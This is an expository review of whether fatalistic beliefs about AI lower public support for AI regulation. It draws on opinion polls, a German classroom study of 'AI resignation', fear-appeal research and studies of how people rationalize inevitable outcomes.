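# Whether fatalism about AI lowers public support for AI regulation

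## What fatalism about AI is and what counts as support for regulation

Fatalism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief that people cannot change the course of AI, or cannot change the harm it will do. Psychologists who study fear messages, such as the warnings on cigarette packs, predict that people who feel threatened and see no effective remedy will stop trying to protect themselves and try to feel less afraid instead. Pollsters find both a sense that AI development is inevitable and strong public demand for rules. The Future of Life Institute reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that about half of US adults expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, while 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Navigator Research found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans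 Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025.

People who say "It's too late to stop AI" may be making a forecast, complaining about governments or remarking on their own lack of influence, and they may still want somebody to try. *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, a Live Science article, reported that the site's readers thought it was too late to stop the progression of AI. In the accompanying poll, 46 percent of the roughly 1,700 readers who chose to answer said that humanity must stop developing AI now. The respondents were self-selected, so the results can't be generalized to the public. Still, a reader could consistently hold both views, since one is about what will happen and the other is about what should.

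### Four beliefs under one name

The mildest belief, *expected development*, is that somebody will build very advanced AI whatever people want. For the Future of Life Institute's survey, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults, "When do you think the following will be developed?" (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The question covered AI as good as human experts and AI far better than any human, with answers from "Already exists" to "Never." People who pick a date are only predicting when the AI will arrive. In the same survey, 83 percent thought that curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, so many of those who expect it presumably welcome it. Picking a date also doesn't necessarily mean believing that AI will be built whatever people want. A person may expect superhuman AI in ten years because nobody is seriously trying to prevent it, and think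 that a serious attempt would succeed.

*Expected catastrophe* is the belief that AI will cause disaster whatever anyone does. Poll questions about extinction come close to measuring this belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. But a voter who says "likely" may mean likely on the present course. To identify fatalists, a pollster would have to ask whether AI would cause disaster even with strict rules in force. Bryson Gillette's researchers instead asked how likely advanced AI was to do significant harm to humanity *without* proper safeguards. A respondent who thinks such harm is likely has a reason to support safeguards, so that answer should not be counted as fatalism.

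People can also have *doubt about control*, the belief that governments or treaties could not control AI even if they tried. For the Pew Research Center study *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 67 percent had little or none. The question does not separate doubt that any government could do the job from doubt that the present one will. Some of the doubt is probably about the present administration, since Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans and the White House changed hands between Pew's 2024 survey and this one.

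The last belief, *personal powerlessness*, is that nothing one does oneself makes a difference. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 57 percent of people surveyed in June 2025 said they had not too much control or none over whether AI is part of their own lives, and 61 percent wanted more. The question is narrow, because an office worker with no say over the software her employer buys may still think that her vote makes a difference.

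A person can hold any of these beliefs without holding all of them. A programmer who expects superhuman AI by 2030, likes the idea and thinks regulators are competent has only expected development. Someone else may think that no government could ever control the AI industry, but that the technology will stop advancing on its own. That person has doubt about control without expected development. Bryson Gillette's survey allowed for this view by letting respondents who thought superhuman AI would never arrive attribute that to either technical limits or government. A nurse may feel powerless over the triage system in her hospital but be sure that a law would solve the problem.

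Expected catastrophe is the least independent of the four, because if disaster will come whatever anyone does, no treaty can prevent it. But someone who expects the worst in the long run might still think governments can deal with faked videos or biased hiring software in the meantime, and want rules for those.

### From endorsement to costly support

"Regulation" also covers several different policies. Safety rules let companies keep developing AI under certain conditions, such as testing a system before release, as drug makers must do with drugs. A pause stops development until someone meets a condition, usually proof of safety. A treaty binds several countries and works only if they comply. *Endorsement* means telling a pollster that one favors one of these policies, which requires no sacrifice.

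Support for one measure does not reliably predict support for another. In the Bryson Gillette survey, an immediate pause had nine points less support than heavy regulation, and its supporters were somewhat different people. The pause ranked second among the approaches offered for respondents with household incomes under $50,000, but outside the top three for those with household incomes above $100,000.

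*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used two separate scores. One averaged agreement with public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI down. The other averaged agreement with a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on the data centers big enough to train it, and a global ban on sentient machines. Two scores are better than a single question about "regulation," but the score for bans can't show whether people object to the ban or to the word "global." Finding out would require a separate question about a treaty.

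Many polls are even vaguer. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports for the AP-NORC polling center that eight in ten US adults think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. That is support for a goal, which people may share even if they doubt that any government can reach it.

Fatalism could plausibly affect these outcomes in different ways. A pause looks futile if somebody will build AI regardless, but that expectation is no obstacle to supporting safety rules and may even be the reason to want them, much as people in earthquake country want building codes. Doubting that rival governments will keep their word is a strong reason to oppose a treaty but hardly a reason to oppose a domestic testing requirement. So evidence that fatalists reject a pause wouldn't show that they reject inspections.

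*Costly support* is support that takes money, time or effort, such as paying a tax, signing a petition, campaigning, or letting the issue decide one's vote. It can lag far behind belief in the danger. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Fatalism would produce this pattern, since people have little reason to vote on an issue they think is already lost. The pattern also fits Jain's more ordinary explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives.

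Experiments on persuasion provide better evidence that people's opinions and actions can diverge. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who talked with an AI chatbot for about seven minutes. With some participants, the chatbot argued for one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. With a control group, it discussed a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive chatbots raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, and also shifted opinions.

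However, the chatbots that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinion and its effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither figure differed reliably from zero. A chatbot instructed to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who already had.

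Samples of fifteen and eight data points could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Typing in an email address also takes little effort compared with other political acts, and the experiments were not about fatalism. But the result about existing supporters is directly relevant to AI, where most people already support rules. Fatalism might leave that support unchanged but make people less likely to act on it. A fatalist can tick "strongly support" on a survey, which takes little effort, but decline to sign a petition because it seems pointless. A researcher who asked only the survey question would then conclude that fatalism makes no difference.

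### "AI resignation" among German students

In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), three researchers at Osnabrück University, use the term "AI resignation" for a kind of fatalism about AI heard in classrooms. It is an outlook on the future that forms when young people meet AI everywhere and keep hearing that it is inevitable, and so experience "a diminished power to act and a sense that the future is foreclosed." The researchers attribute it to the technology and the way companies talk about it, rather than to personal weakness. They extend the idea of "digital resignation," which earlier scholars used to describe people who want control of their personal data but think it impossible, from privacy to the future in general.

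The material comes from about 20 workshops that the authors held in 2024 and 2025 for students aged 15 to 18 in Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin. The workshops were lessons on data protection, predictive analytics and the stories people tell about AI. The authors wrote down striking remarks from memory afterward, according to a German companion paper (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff 2025, *KI-Resignation als Zukunftsgefühl*).

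They sort the students' accounts into four "contradictory pulls." Students enjoyed their apps but felt trapped by them, because leaving social media would mean being left out. They got answers from ChatGPT without effort but worried about what this did to them ("I think we're all just getting dumber"). They set limits on their screen time and then overrode them. They also had ambitions that they no longer trusted. One eleventh grader had always wanted to be an architect but was now unsure, because AI would probably be able to do the work soon.

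Most of this combines an expectation that AI will develop with a feeling of personal powerlessness. The students quoted say almost nothing about whether a government could control AI, and they don't mention human extinction, although the workshops touched on it. Their remarks also differ on how resignation affects what a person wants. The question "What am I supposed to do about it?" came up repeatedly, and Siebold and colleagues hear both helplessness and a clear wish for change in it. Another student objected to data collection because it destroys privacy, but added that the matter was no longer interesting. Only this student has stopped caring in the way that research on fear messages predicts.

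The companion paper also suggests a less obvious way resignation might weaken demand for rules. When screen-time limits failed, students mostly blamed their own lack of self-control and seldom the apps' design. Several insisted that each person must decide what to reveal online. A teenager who thinks the problem is her own willpower has no particular reason to want a law to address it, even if she is hopeful about politics.

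Siebold and colleagues also argue that resignation serves the AI industry, partly because it saps "political resistance in the form of stricter regulation." They did not test this claim, since their study is qualitative and did not measure support for any policy. They do not claim that the students are representative, and they concede that the workshops may have brought out or strengthened some of the statements. A lesson on the power of technology companies could well have produced the resignation they recorded.

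Their claim is close to the view that resigned people stop wanting protection, because people who see no workable remedy try to manage their fear instead. A different view holds that people come to like whatever they think is inevitable, so their demand for rules falls as their opinion of AI improves. The view most at odds with both is that resigned people still want rules, because feeling unable to act themselves is a reason to want someone more powerful to do it.

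## The view that resignation ends the wish for protection

The case that fatalism weakens support for AI rules comes from health psychology. Since the 1950s, researchers have run experiments on *fear appeals*, which are frightening messages about dangers such as lung cancer, tetanus or drunk driving, accompanied by advice on how to avoid the danger. They measure whether these messages change people's attitudes, intentions or behavior. Two theories from this work explain why someone who fears AI but sees no remedy might not ask for protection.

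### Protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975. On his account, a person facing a danger estimates how bad the harm would be (severity), how likely it is to happen to them (vulnerability) and how well the recommended action would prevent it (*response efficacy*). Rogers supposed that people multiply the three estimates:

protection motivation = severity × vulnerability × response efficacy

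Suppose a voter rates the severity of an AI disaster at 0.9 out of 1, its likelihood at 0.5 and the efficacy of a proposed law at 0.6. Multiplying these gives a motivation of 0.27. If she decides that the law would do nothing, her motivation falls to zero, however bad or likely she thinks the disaster is. She then has no more reason to want the law than someone who thinks AI is harmless. Older theories of motivation had the same feature. *Protection Motivation Theory*, a review of Rogers's theory, credits Victor Vroom (1964) with the rule that motivation is zero unless people both value an outcome and expect to get it.

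Rogers revised the theory in 1983 and grouped its terms into two appraisals. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of security warnings, lists the terms in full. In the *threat appraisal*, severity, vulnerability and fear motivate a person to seek protection, while the rewards of carrying on as before weaken that motivation. With AI, those rewards might be a chatbot that does one's paperwork or the hope of new medicines. In the *coping appraisal*, response efficacy and *self-efficacy*, the feeling of being able to carry out the action, have to outweigh the action's costs. Supporting a pause might mean waiting longer for those medicines, and campaigning for one takes up free time.

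The main addition was self-efficacy, which Maddux and Rogers tested in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (1983) by giving 153 undergraduate smokers made-up educational essays. The essays differed in how likely and how serious they made the health effects of smoking sound, how much they claimed quitting would help, and how much control they told smokers they had over the habit.

The multiplication rule did less well. Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, gave 89 undergraduates descriptions of a hypothetical danger, varying its severity, its probability and the efficacy of the remedy. The students' intentions fitted a sum of these three factors much better than a product. In a sum, severity and probability still count when efficacy is zero, so a fatalist would want protection less than a hopeful person who was equally afraid, but more than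 someone who wasn't afraid at all.

One experiment with 89 students can't settle the matter, and others point the other way. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, report that tests of the theory usually find that the effect of at least one threat judgment depends on at least one efficacy judgment. The claim that resignation *ends* the wish for protection requires threat and efficacy to combine in something like a product, so that believing nothing can be done cancels the effect of the threat. If the two simply add, they support only the claim that resignation weakens the wish.

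### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Rogers's theory doesn't explain what frightened people do when they don't protect themselves. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, tried to explain this in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), which introduced the *extended parallel process model*. She took from the psychologist Howard Leventhal the idea that people can respond to a threat by controlling either the danger or their fear, but Leventhal had never managed to specify when they do one or the other.

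In Witte's model, people judge the threat first, and if they think it trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, US health officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, because people underestimated how dangerous radon was and believed their own homes had less of it than average.

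People who feel threatened by a message then ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message doesn't tell them, they fall back on what they already believe, so a fatalist will doubt both after any warning about AI that leaves out the remedy.

If people's sense of efficacy outweighs the threat, they control the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behavior. If the threat outweighs their sense of efficacy, they control their fear instead. They deny the danger, avoid thinking about it, or feel manipulated and turn against the people warning them, which Witte calls reactance. In this sequence, resignation leads to denial and avoidance. Witte gives "It's too late for me" as one example of the thoughts that start fear control.

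Witte calls the point where threat overtakes efficacy the *critical point*. Someone with moderate confidence in a remedy becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, until the threat suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. So a campaign that makes AI sound increasingly dangerous without making any remedy sound more workable could lose supporters it had already gained.

Witte illustrated the weighing with made-up scores for AIDS and condoms. The table keeps her numbers but uses questions about AI, which two imaginary people answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

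| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to harm me | 6 | 6 |
| AI is likely to harm people like me | 5 | 5 |
| The harm would be serious | 7 | 7 |
| The harm would be permanent | 4 | 4 |
| **Perceived threat** | **22** | **22** |
| Strict rules would prevent the harm | 2 | 6 |
| AI companies would have to obey them | 1 | 5 |
| I could help to get such rules passed | 3 | 7 |
| Helping would be easy for me | 1 | 5 |
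| **Perceived efficacy** | **7** | **23** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **−15** | **+1** |

Maria and Tom are equally worried. Maria's score is far below zero, so she would be expected to control her fear, perhaps by skipping articles about AI or deciding that the experts exaggerate. Tom's score is 1, so he would be expected to control the danger. If a documentary raised his threat score by two points without changing his efficacy score, he would fall to −1 and be expected to control his fear instead.

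Rogers has two rules for combining threat and efficacy. If they are added, Maria scores 29 and Tom 45, so she has about two thirds of his motivation. If they are multiplied, she scores 154 and he scores 506, so she has less than a third. These ratios depend on where the scale starts, so they are only illustrations. Maria's worry works against protection only in Witte's model. Under either of Rogers's rules, she wants protection more with a threat score of 22 than she would with a score of 10.

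With real data, Witte first standardizes the threat and efficacy scores, so that each score measures how far a person is from the sample's average. Standardized scores always average zero, so some people in any sample will fall below the line even if everybody feels fairly capable. The method therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the public has given up. In Witte's first pilot study, with 40 students, the line split the sample almost in half. The students below it had less favorable attitudes toward condoms than the others, but the two groups' intentions to use condoms did not differ reliably. Witte described the results as preliminary.

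### What happens when strong fear meets low efficacy

Researchers have since pooled the fear-appeal experiments in several meta-analyses. Most of these report an effect size called *d*, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.3 means the average person in the frightened group scores higher than about 62 percent of the comparison group.

Frightening messages influence people a little on average. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found an effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior together. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) found an effect of 0.31 on intentions and behavior across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. The similarity of these results is weaker evidence than it would be from independent papers,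 because Bigsby and Albarracín started from the earlier paper's list of studies and Albarracín worked on both.

Frightened people do much more to protect themselves when they believe the remedy works. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior, and just six qualified. Raising efficacy increased protective behavior when the threat was high, with an effect size of 0.71, but had no effect when the threat was low. Bigsby and Albarracín found a similar effect in 19 comparisons, with 2,166 participants, in which everyone received a high-fear message. Adding information about efficacy raised intentions and behavior, with an effect size of 0.79. These findings are the best evidence for the resignation view, since they suggest that Tom will do much more than Maria although both are equally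 afraid.

The meta-analysts disagree about whether fear makes a person like Maria *less* willing to protect herself than if nobody had frightened her. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that fear appeals without a statement about efficacy backfire, from a weak one, that they are only less effective. They found an effect of 0.43 for messages with such a statement and 0.21 for messages without one. Because the second effect was still clearly positive, they rejected the strong hypothesis. They also reported "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

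Peters and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their six experiments, raising the threat increased protective behavior by 0.31 when efficacy was high and had no effect when it was low. They conclude that campaigners should use threats only after pilot studies have shown that the campaign raises efficacy. Still, they did not find that threats reduced protective behavior when efficacy was low.

Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which covered more than 100 articles, gives some support to both sides. Strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses, as Witte's model predicts. In the abridged French version, Allen and Witte report that stronger fear appeals went with more defensiveness (a correlation of 0.20), and that people who were more defensive followed the advice less (−0.18). Yet messages with high threat and low efficacy persuaded people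 more than those with low threat and low efficacy, and the interaction between threat and efficacy was not statistically significant. Allen and Witte warned health campaigners of a "boomerang effect", and the results on defensiveness give a reason for that warning, although the results on persuasion don't show such an effect.

Both findings could be true of the same person. Someone may switch off the news whenever AI comes up and still tell a pollster that they support regulating it.

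Tannenbaum and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness as a test of fatalism, because a message that doesn't mention efficacy doesn't make its readers believe that efficacy is low. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet without advice already knows that quitting helps, whereas an AI fatalist thinks the remedy would fail. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore separated messages that omitted efficacy from those that cast doubt on it, such as a warning that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. Fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect of 0.23, in 17 comparisons with 1,311 participants. Those that cast doubt on both the remedy and people's ability to carry it out had an effect of 0.17, in eight comparisons with 543 participants.

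So even discouraging messages did not backfire on average. Bigsby and Albarracín decline to draw conclusions from so few studies. Such studies are rare, probably because researchers think it unethical to make people feel helpless about their health. Bigsby and Albarracín also suspect that experimenters tend to write more persuasive messages for the frightened group than for the comparison group, which would make fear look more effective than it is.

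Results vary widely between single experiments. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' database, a frightening message about bulimia that described getting help as hard made people less likely to seek it (−0.60), while a version that described it as easy made them much more likely to (1.40). Each of those figures comes from only 22 people. In a 2009 experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, with more than 270 people in each comparison, the effect was −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy. That looks like the pattern in Peters and colleagues' six studies, where fear had no effect when efficacy was low. Specialists still disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes how a 2018 review by Gerjo Kok and colleagues, who think fear appeals work only in very rare cases, restarted the debate. The pooled evidence gives more support to the claim that low efficacy weakens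 a frightening message than to the claim that it makes the message backfire.

The reviews also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters, which affects how well the theory carries over to AI. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, concludes that campaigners should above all strengthen self-efficacy, people's belief that they can carry out the remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín, by contrast, found that fear appeals worked better when they included evidence that the remedy works (an effect size of 0.35, against 0.18 without it), but that reassuring people about their own ability made no difference (0.29 with reassurance and 0.31 without). They add that only one of the experiments they found had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so the lack of a difference could be due to limited research rather than how people respond.

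### From personal acts to government action

The main objection to applying these findings to AI is that the experiments are about things people do for themselves. Four fifths of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis concerned health, and about half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. A student has to put on her own sunscreen, but a regulator would inspect an AI company's safety tests for her, so it isn't clear what self-efficacy would mean in that case.

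Endorsing an AI law also takes far less effort than quitting smoking. A smoker who thinks quitting is useless avoids an ordeal by not trying, but a voter who thinks the law would be useless saves no effort by telling a pollster that she opposes it. In the revised protection motivation theory, efficacy has to outweigh the burden of responding. Since endorsement takes almost no effort, even a voter who gives the law one chance in twenty of working has reason to endorse it. The theory therefore implies that fatalism should reduce more demanding support, such as spending weekends campaigning for the law, much more than it reduces endorsement.

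Defenders of the theory can reply by replacing self-efficacy with a belief about whoever would address the threat. This could be *collective efficacy*, a person's sense of how well a group or society can solve a problem together, or trust that the government can pass a law and enforce it. Maria would then control the danger if she thought Congress could restrain AI companies, even if she could do nothing herself, and control her fear if she thought it couldn't. Bigsby and Albarracín's results make this reply more plausible, because if response efficacy accounts for most of the effect in health, the part of the theory that applies most easily to laws also has the best evidence.

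Substituting trust in government for efficacy is a new hypothesis, however. The four meta-analyses covered people's beliefs about a remedy and about themselves, so they don't test whether doubts about a government have the same effect. Studies of climate change come closer to testing this, because the main remedies there are also policies. Trust in government is also an imperfect substitute for efficacy, since it changes with the party in power. And people who distrust their government may well distrust AI companies too, which would make the threat seem larger and rules more urgent.

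Witte meant her model to cover technological hazards. She placed radioactive waste, reactor accidents and DNA technology among the risks that people find threatening and feel unable to control. AI presumably belongs there too, since it is new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. She admitted that her terms only imperfectly match the research on how people perceive such risks.

She expects people living next to a nuclear reactor to deny the danger, ignore it or join angry protests, and she counts all three as fear control. This raises a larger problem because, for a study of public opinion, a protest against a reactor is a demand for protection, and one that takes effort. If marching outside an AI company also counts as fear control, low efficacy could lead some people to press harder for regulation. The resignation view holds only if low efficacy leads mostly to denial and avoidance.

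A French poll that Witte quotes suggests that resignation often doesn't end the wish for protection. After the Chernobyl accident, pollsters asked people near the nuclear power stations at Chinon and Civaux what they wanted to know. Only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while another 40 percent wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened, and 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity. Witte takes this as evidence that people want a greater sense of control. These people could do very little about a reactor themselves, yet many wanted to know about protection instead of avoiding the subject. However, the pollsters did not ask whether they supported stricter rules, and people who avoid a subject may also avoid surveys about it.

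### Predictions for the four kinds of fatalism

The resignation view's clearest prediction is about *doubt about control*. Someone who thinks no government could control AI will expect almost any rule to fail, which means they have low response efficacy. If they are also afraid, they should support regulation less than equally frightened people who trust that rules would work. How much less depends on which version of the theory is right. If the effects of threat and efficacy multiply, support disappears as efficacy approaches zero. If the effects add, a worried doubter still supports regulation more than an unworried one does. On Witte's model, greater worry should push the doubter further toward denial and avoidance. Researchers can tell these versions apart only if they measure worry and doubt in the same people.

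For *expected catastrophe*, threat is as high as possible and nothing seems able to reduce it, so fear control should be at its strongest. This prediction is hard to check because people who have dealt with their fear by denying the danger will tell a pollster they aren't worried, and Witte points out that people who are avoiding a threat won't know they are doing it. Anyone who calmly reports that AI will destroy humanity has at least not denied the danger.

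*Expected development* should make little difference by itself, except that it lowers the response efficacy of a pause. People who expect the technology and look forward to it are like the homeowners who never tested for radon. They may show little interest in regulation because they feel no threat, and a researcher who didn't ask about worry could mistake them for people who had given up.

The original theory and the version adapted to policy disagree about *personal powerlessness*. In the original, low self-efficacy is enough to start fear control, so people who feel powerless should lose interest in protection. In the adapted version, they should still endorse a law as long as they think the government can act. Both versions imply that they are less likely to sign petitions, march or give money.

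## The view that people warm to what they think is inevitable

Fatalism could also lower support for AI rules among people who aren't afraid. Suppose an accountant becomes convinced that AI will soon do most of her firm's bookkeeping, whether she likes it or not. She may begin to think more about the tedious work it would spare her and less about the colleagues it would replace. As she warms to the prospect, she may see less need for a law to slow it down. Psychologists use the term *rationalization* for coming to see something as better because it seems certain to happen. Unlike the fear control that Witte described, it can occur without a threat, and it improves a person's opinion of AI instead of making them want to avoid the subject.

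### Elections and tuition fees

People generally expect the things they want. In a 1975 study of 39 possible future events, people's ratings of how likely and how desirable the events were had an average correlation of 0.54. Wishful thinking could produce that correlation as well as rationalization could. To test whether expectations change preferences, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, manipulated what people expected.

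In the week before the US presidential election of November 2000, the researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall in Palo Alto and on the Stanford campus. Each questionnaire opened with a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within one percent. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

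Republicans liked Bush more when he seemed likelier to win, and they also liked Gore more when he seemed likelier to win. Kay and colleagues call this warming to an unwanted outcome a "sweet lemon" rationalization. The reverse is "sour grapes," or devaluing something desirable that one probably won't get. Democrats showed this reaction when they liked Gore less as his chances fell. Their warming to Bush was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Independents and undecided voters showed neither reaction.

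In a second experiment, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition over the next three years. Some read about a very large increase or decrease and others about a small one. Students minded a large increase less when it seemed more likely, but likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes. So students rationalized only changes that mattered to them, and only to a limited extent, since they still rated increases as much less desirable than decreases. Someone who warmed to AI in this way might still dislike it, but a little less than before.

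### What happens when a change takes effect

The psychologist Kristin Laurin had found that people rationalize situations they feel stuck with. She reasoned that they would feel most stuck with a change once it was in force. She tested this in three field studies, each timed around a real event (Laurin 2018, *Inaugurating Rationalization*).

The first concerned San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 29 residents answered Laurin's survey the day before the ban began and 50 answered the following week. The later group viewed the ban more favorably. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, they saw it as less of an inconvenience and less of a threat to people's rights. But the two groups were small and made up of different people, recruited through Facebook,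 so their views may have differed even before the ban began.

Laurin's second, larger study followed smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant and bar patios in 2015. The smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, and then answered again, 127 of them two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. Estimates changed little among those who answered before the ban, but those who answered afterward said they had done less of their smoking in the forbidden places than they had first reported, as if to persuade themselves that the ban would affect them little. The study found a change in how smokers remembered their habits, which is not quite the same as approval of the law.

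In the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after his inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* notes that the shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony, so pleasant surprise can hardly explain it. The shift seemed to come from a growing sense that his presidency was real.

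Attitudes shifted when the changes took effect, even though everyone had known for two months that Trump would take office and both bans had a starting date. Laurin accepts that people also rationalize in advance, as Kay's respondents did, but her results suggest that the full effect comes only once the change has happened. She suggests that people then feel less able to alter the situation and more able to alter their response to it. A forecast of superhuman AI in 2035 should therefore improve someone's opinion of AI less than AI software their employer installed last week. But Laurin's surveys covered only days or weeks, so they don't show how long the improvement lasts.

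### Finality and consent

A change can take effect without people coming to terms with it. Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2025) argue that rationalization depends on *acceptance*, the feeling that an outcome is settled. A person can accept an outcome in this sense and still dislike it.

Researchers ran seven experiments with 2,557 participants to test whether people warm to what they think is inevitable. Costa's *When Acceptance Kicks In, We Start Liking What We Get* describes one in which people rated the features of several hotels and, two weeks later, learned that their employer had booked one of them. They then gave less weight to that hotel's drawbacks, although they had not chosen it. People also gave less weight to the drawbacks of boring tasks that a computer or a coin flip had assigned to them.

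Two conditions for acceptance matter especially for AI. The first is that the outcome is final, because people accept it more fully when it can no longer change. The second is that people consent to how the decision is made. Workers generally agree that a boss may book the hotel, and voters who lose an election may accept the winner because they think the count was fair. When the researchers promised participants a choice of free gift and then took the choice away without their consent, the participants showed no rationalization.

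### Reactance

The people who lost their choice of gift probably felt *reactance*, an anger at losing freedom that makes people want the forbidden thing more and resent whoever forbade it. Psychologists had good evidence for both rationalization and reactance, although the two are opposites. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that which response people have depends on whether the restriction is certain.

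In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. Another group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students who were told the law was certain liked the lower limits more, and those who were told it was probable liked them less. Both differences came from students who drove often.

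In the second experiment, 258 US residents read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Compared with the control group, those who thought the ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who thought it might fail said it mattered more, even when the researchers described the chance of officials voting against the ban as quite small. The ban had no such effect on people who read that it would apply in India.

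These experiments are small, and the negative reaction in the whole student sample was again only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier work. Kay's students warmed to a tuition increase that had an 80 percent chance of happening, while drivers resented a ban that was very likely to pass, possibly because a fee costs money but forbids nothing and so provokes less anger about freedom. If so, how people respond to "AI is probably coming" will depend on whether they see AI as an expense, an opportunity or something others are forcing on them.

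### Whether AI meets the conditions

People are unlikely to rationalize very advanced AI at present. Its future isn't settled, since companies can still cancel projects and legislatures can still pass laws. Unlike a smoking ban or an inauguration, it also has no set starting date. Someone who expects superhuman AI within ten years may be as sure of it as Americans were of Trump's presidency in December 2016, but most people who call AI inevitable probably have some doubt. In the driving experiments, a little doubt was enough to turn approval into resentment.

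Many people also have little faith in those who are making the decisions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in seven countries and found that citizens generally preferred public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies. Yet Pew found that most Americans don't trust their government to govern AI either, so handing the decisions to officials might not make people accept them. Neither study measured whether people consented to the way the decisions were made, which a test of the theory would need to do.

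The theory therefore allows for resistance as well as acceptance. If a clerk thinks her employer has imposed an AI system on her but a union or a court might still remove it, she has reason to react against it and want stricter rules. A colleague who thinks the system is there to stay may start to see its advantages. Someone who never uses AI and doesn't expect it to affect him should have neither reaction.

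People can also change their minds about what is inevitable. Laurin and colleagues suggested that people in the Middle East had rationalized their regimes while these seemed permanent, and became angrier after learning that similar regimes had fallen. An opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East makes a similar point about smartphones, which had come to seem unavoidable before American school districts started to ban them. If a government stopped even one AI project and the case was well publicized, other projects might likewise look less certain and less acceptable.

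Of the four kinds of fatalism, expected development matters most on this view, although it hardly matters on the resignation view. Calmly expecting AI is enough for people to start rationalizing it, and doubt about control should strengthen this effect by making AI's arrival look more final. Expected catastrophe is harder to rationalize. Laurin and colleagues concede that some changes may be too abhorrent, such as a government announcement that the state will arrange all future marriages. Human extinction surely belongs in that category, although people might persuade themselves that a milder disaster won't be so bad. Personal powerlessness may lead people to make peace with AI they can't escape, or to resent whoever imposed it.

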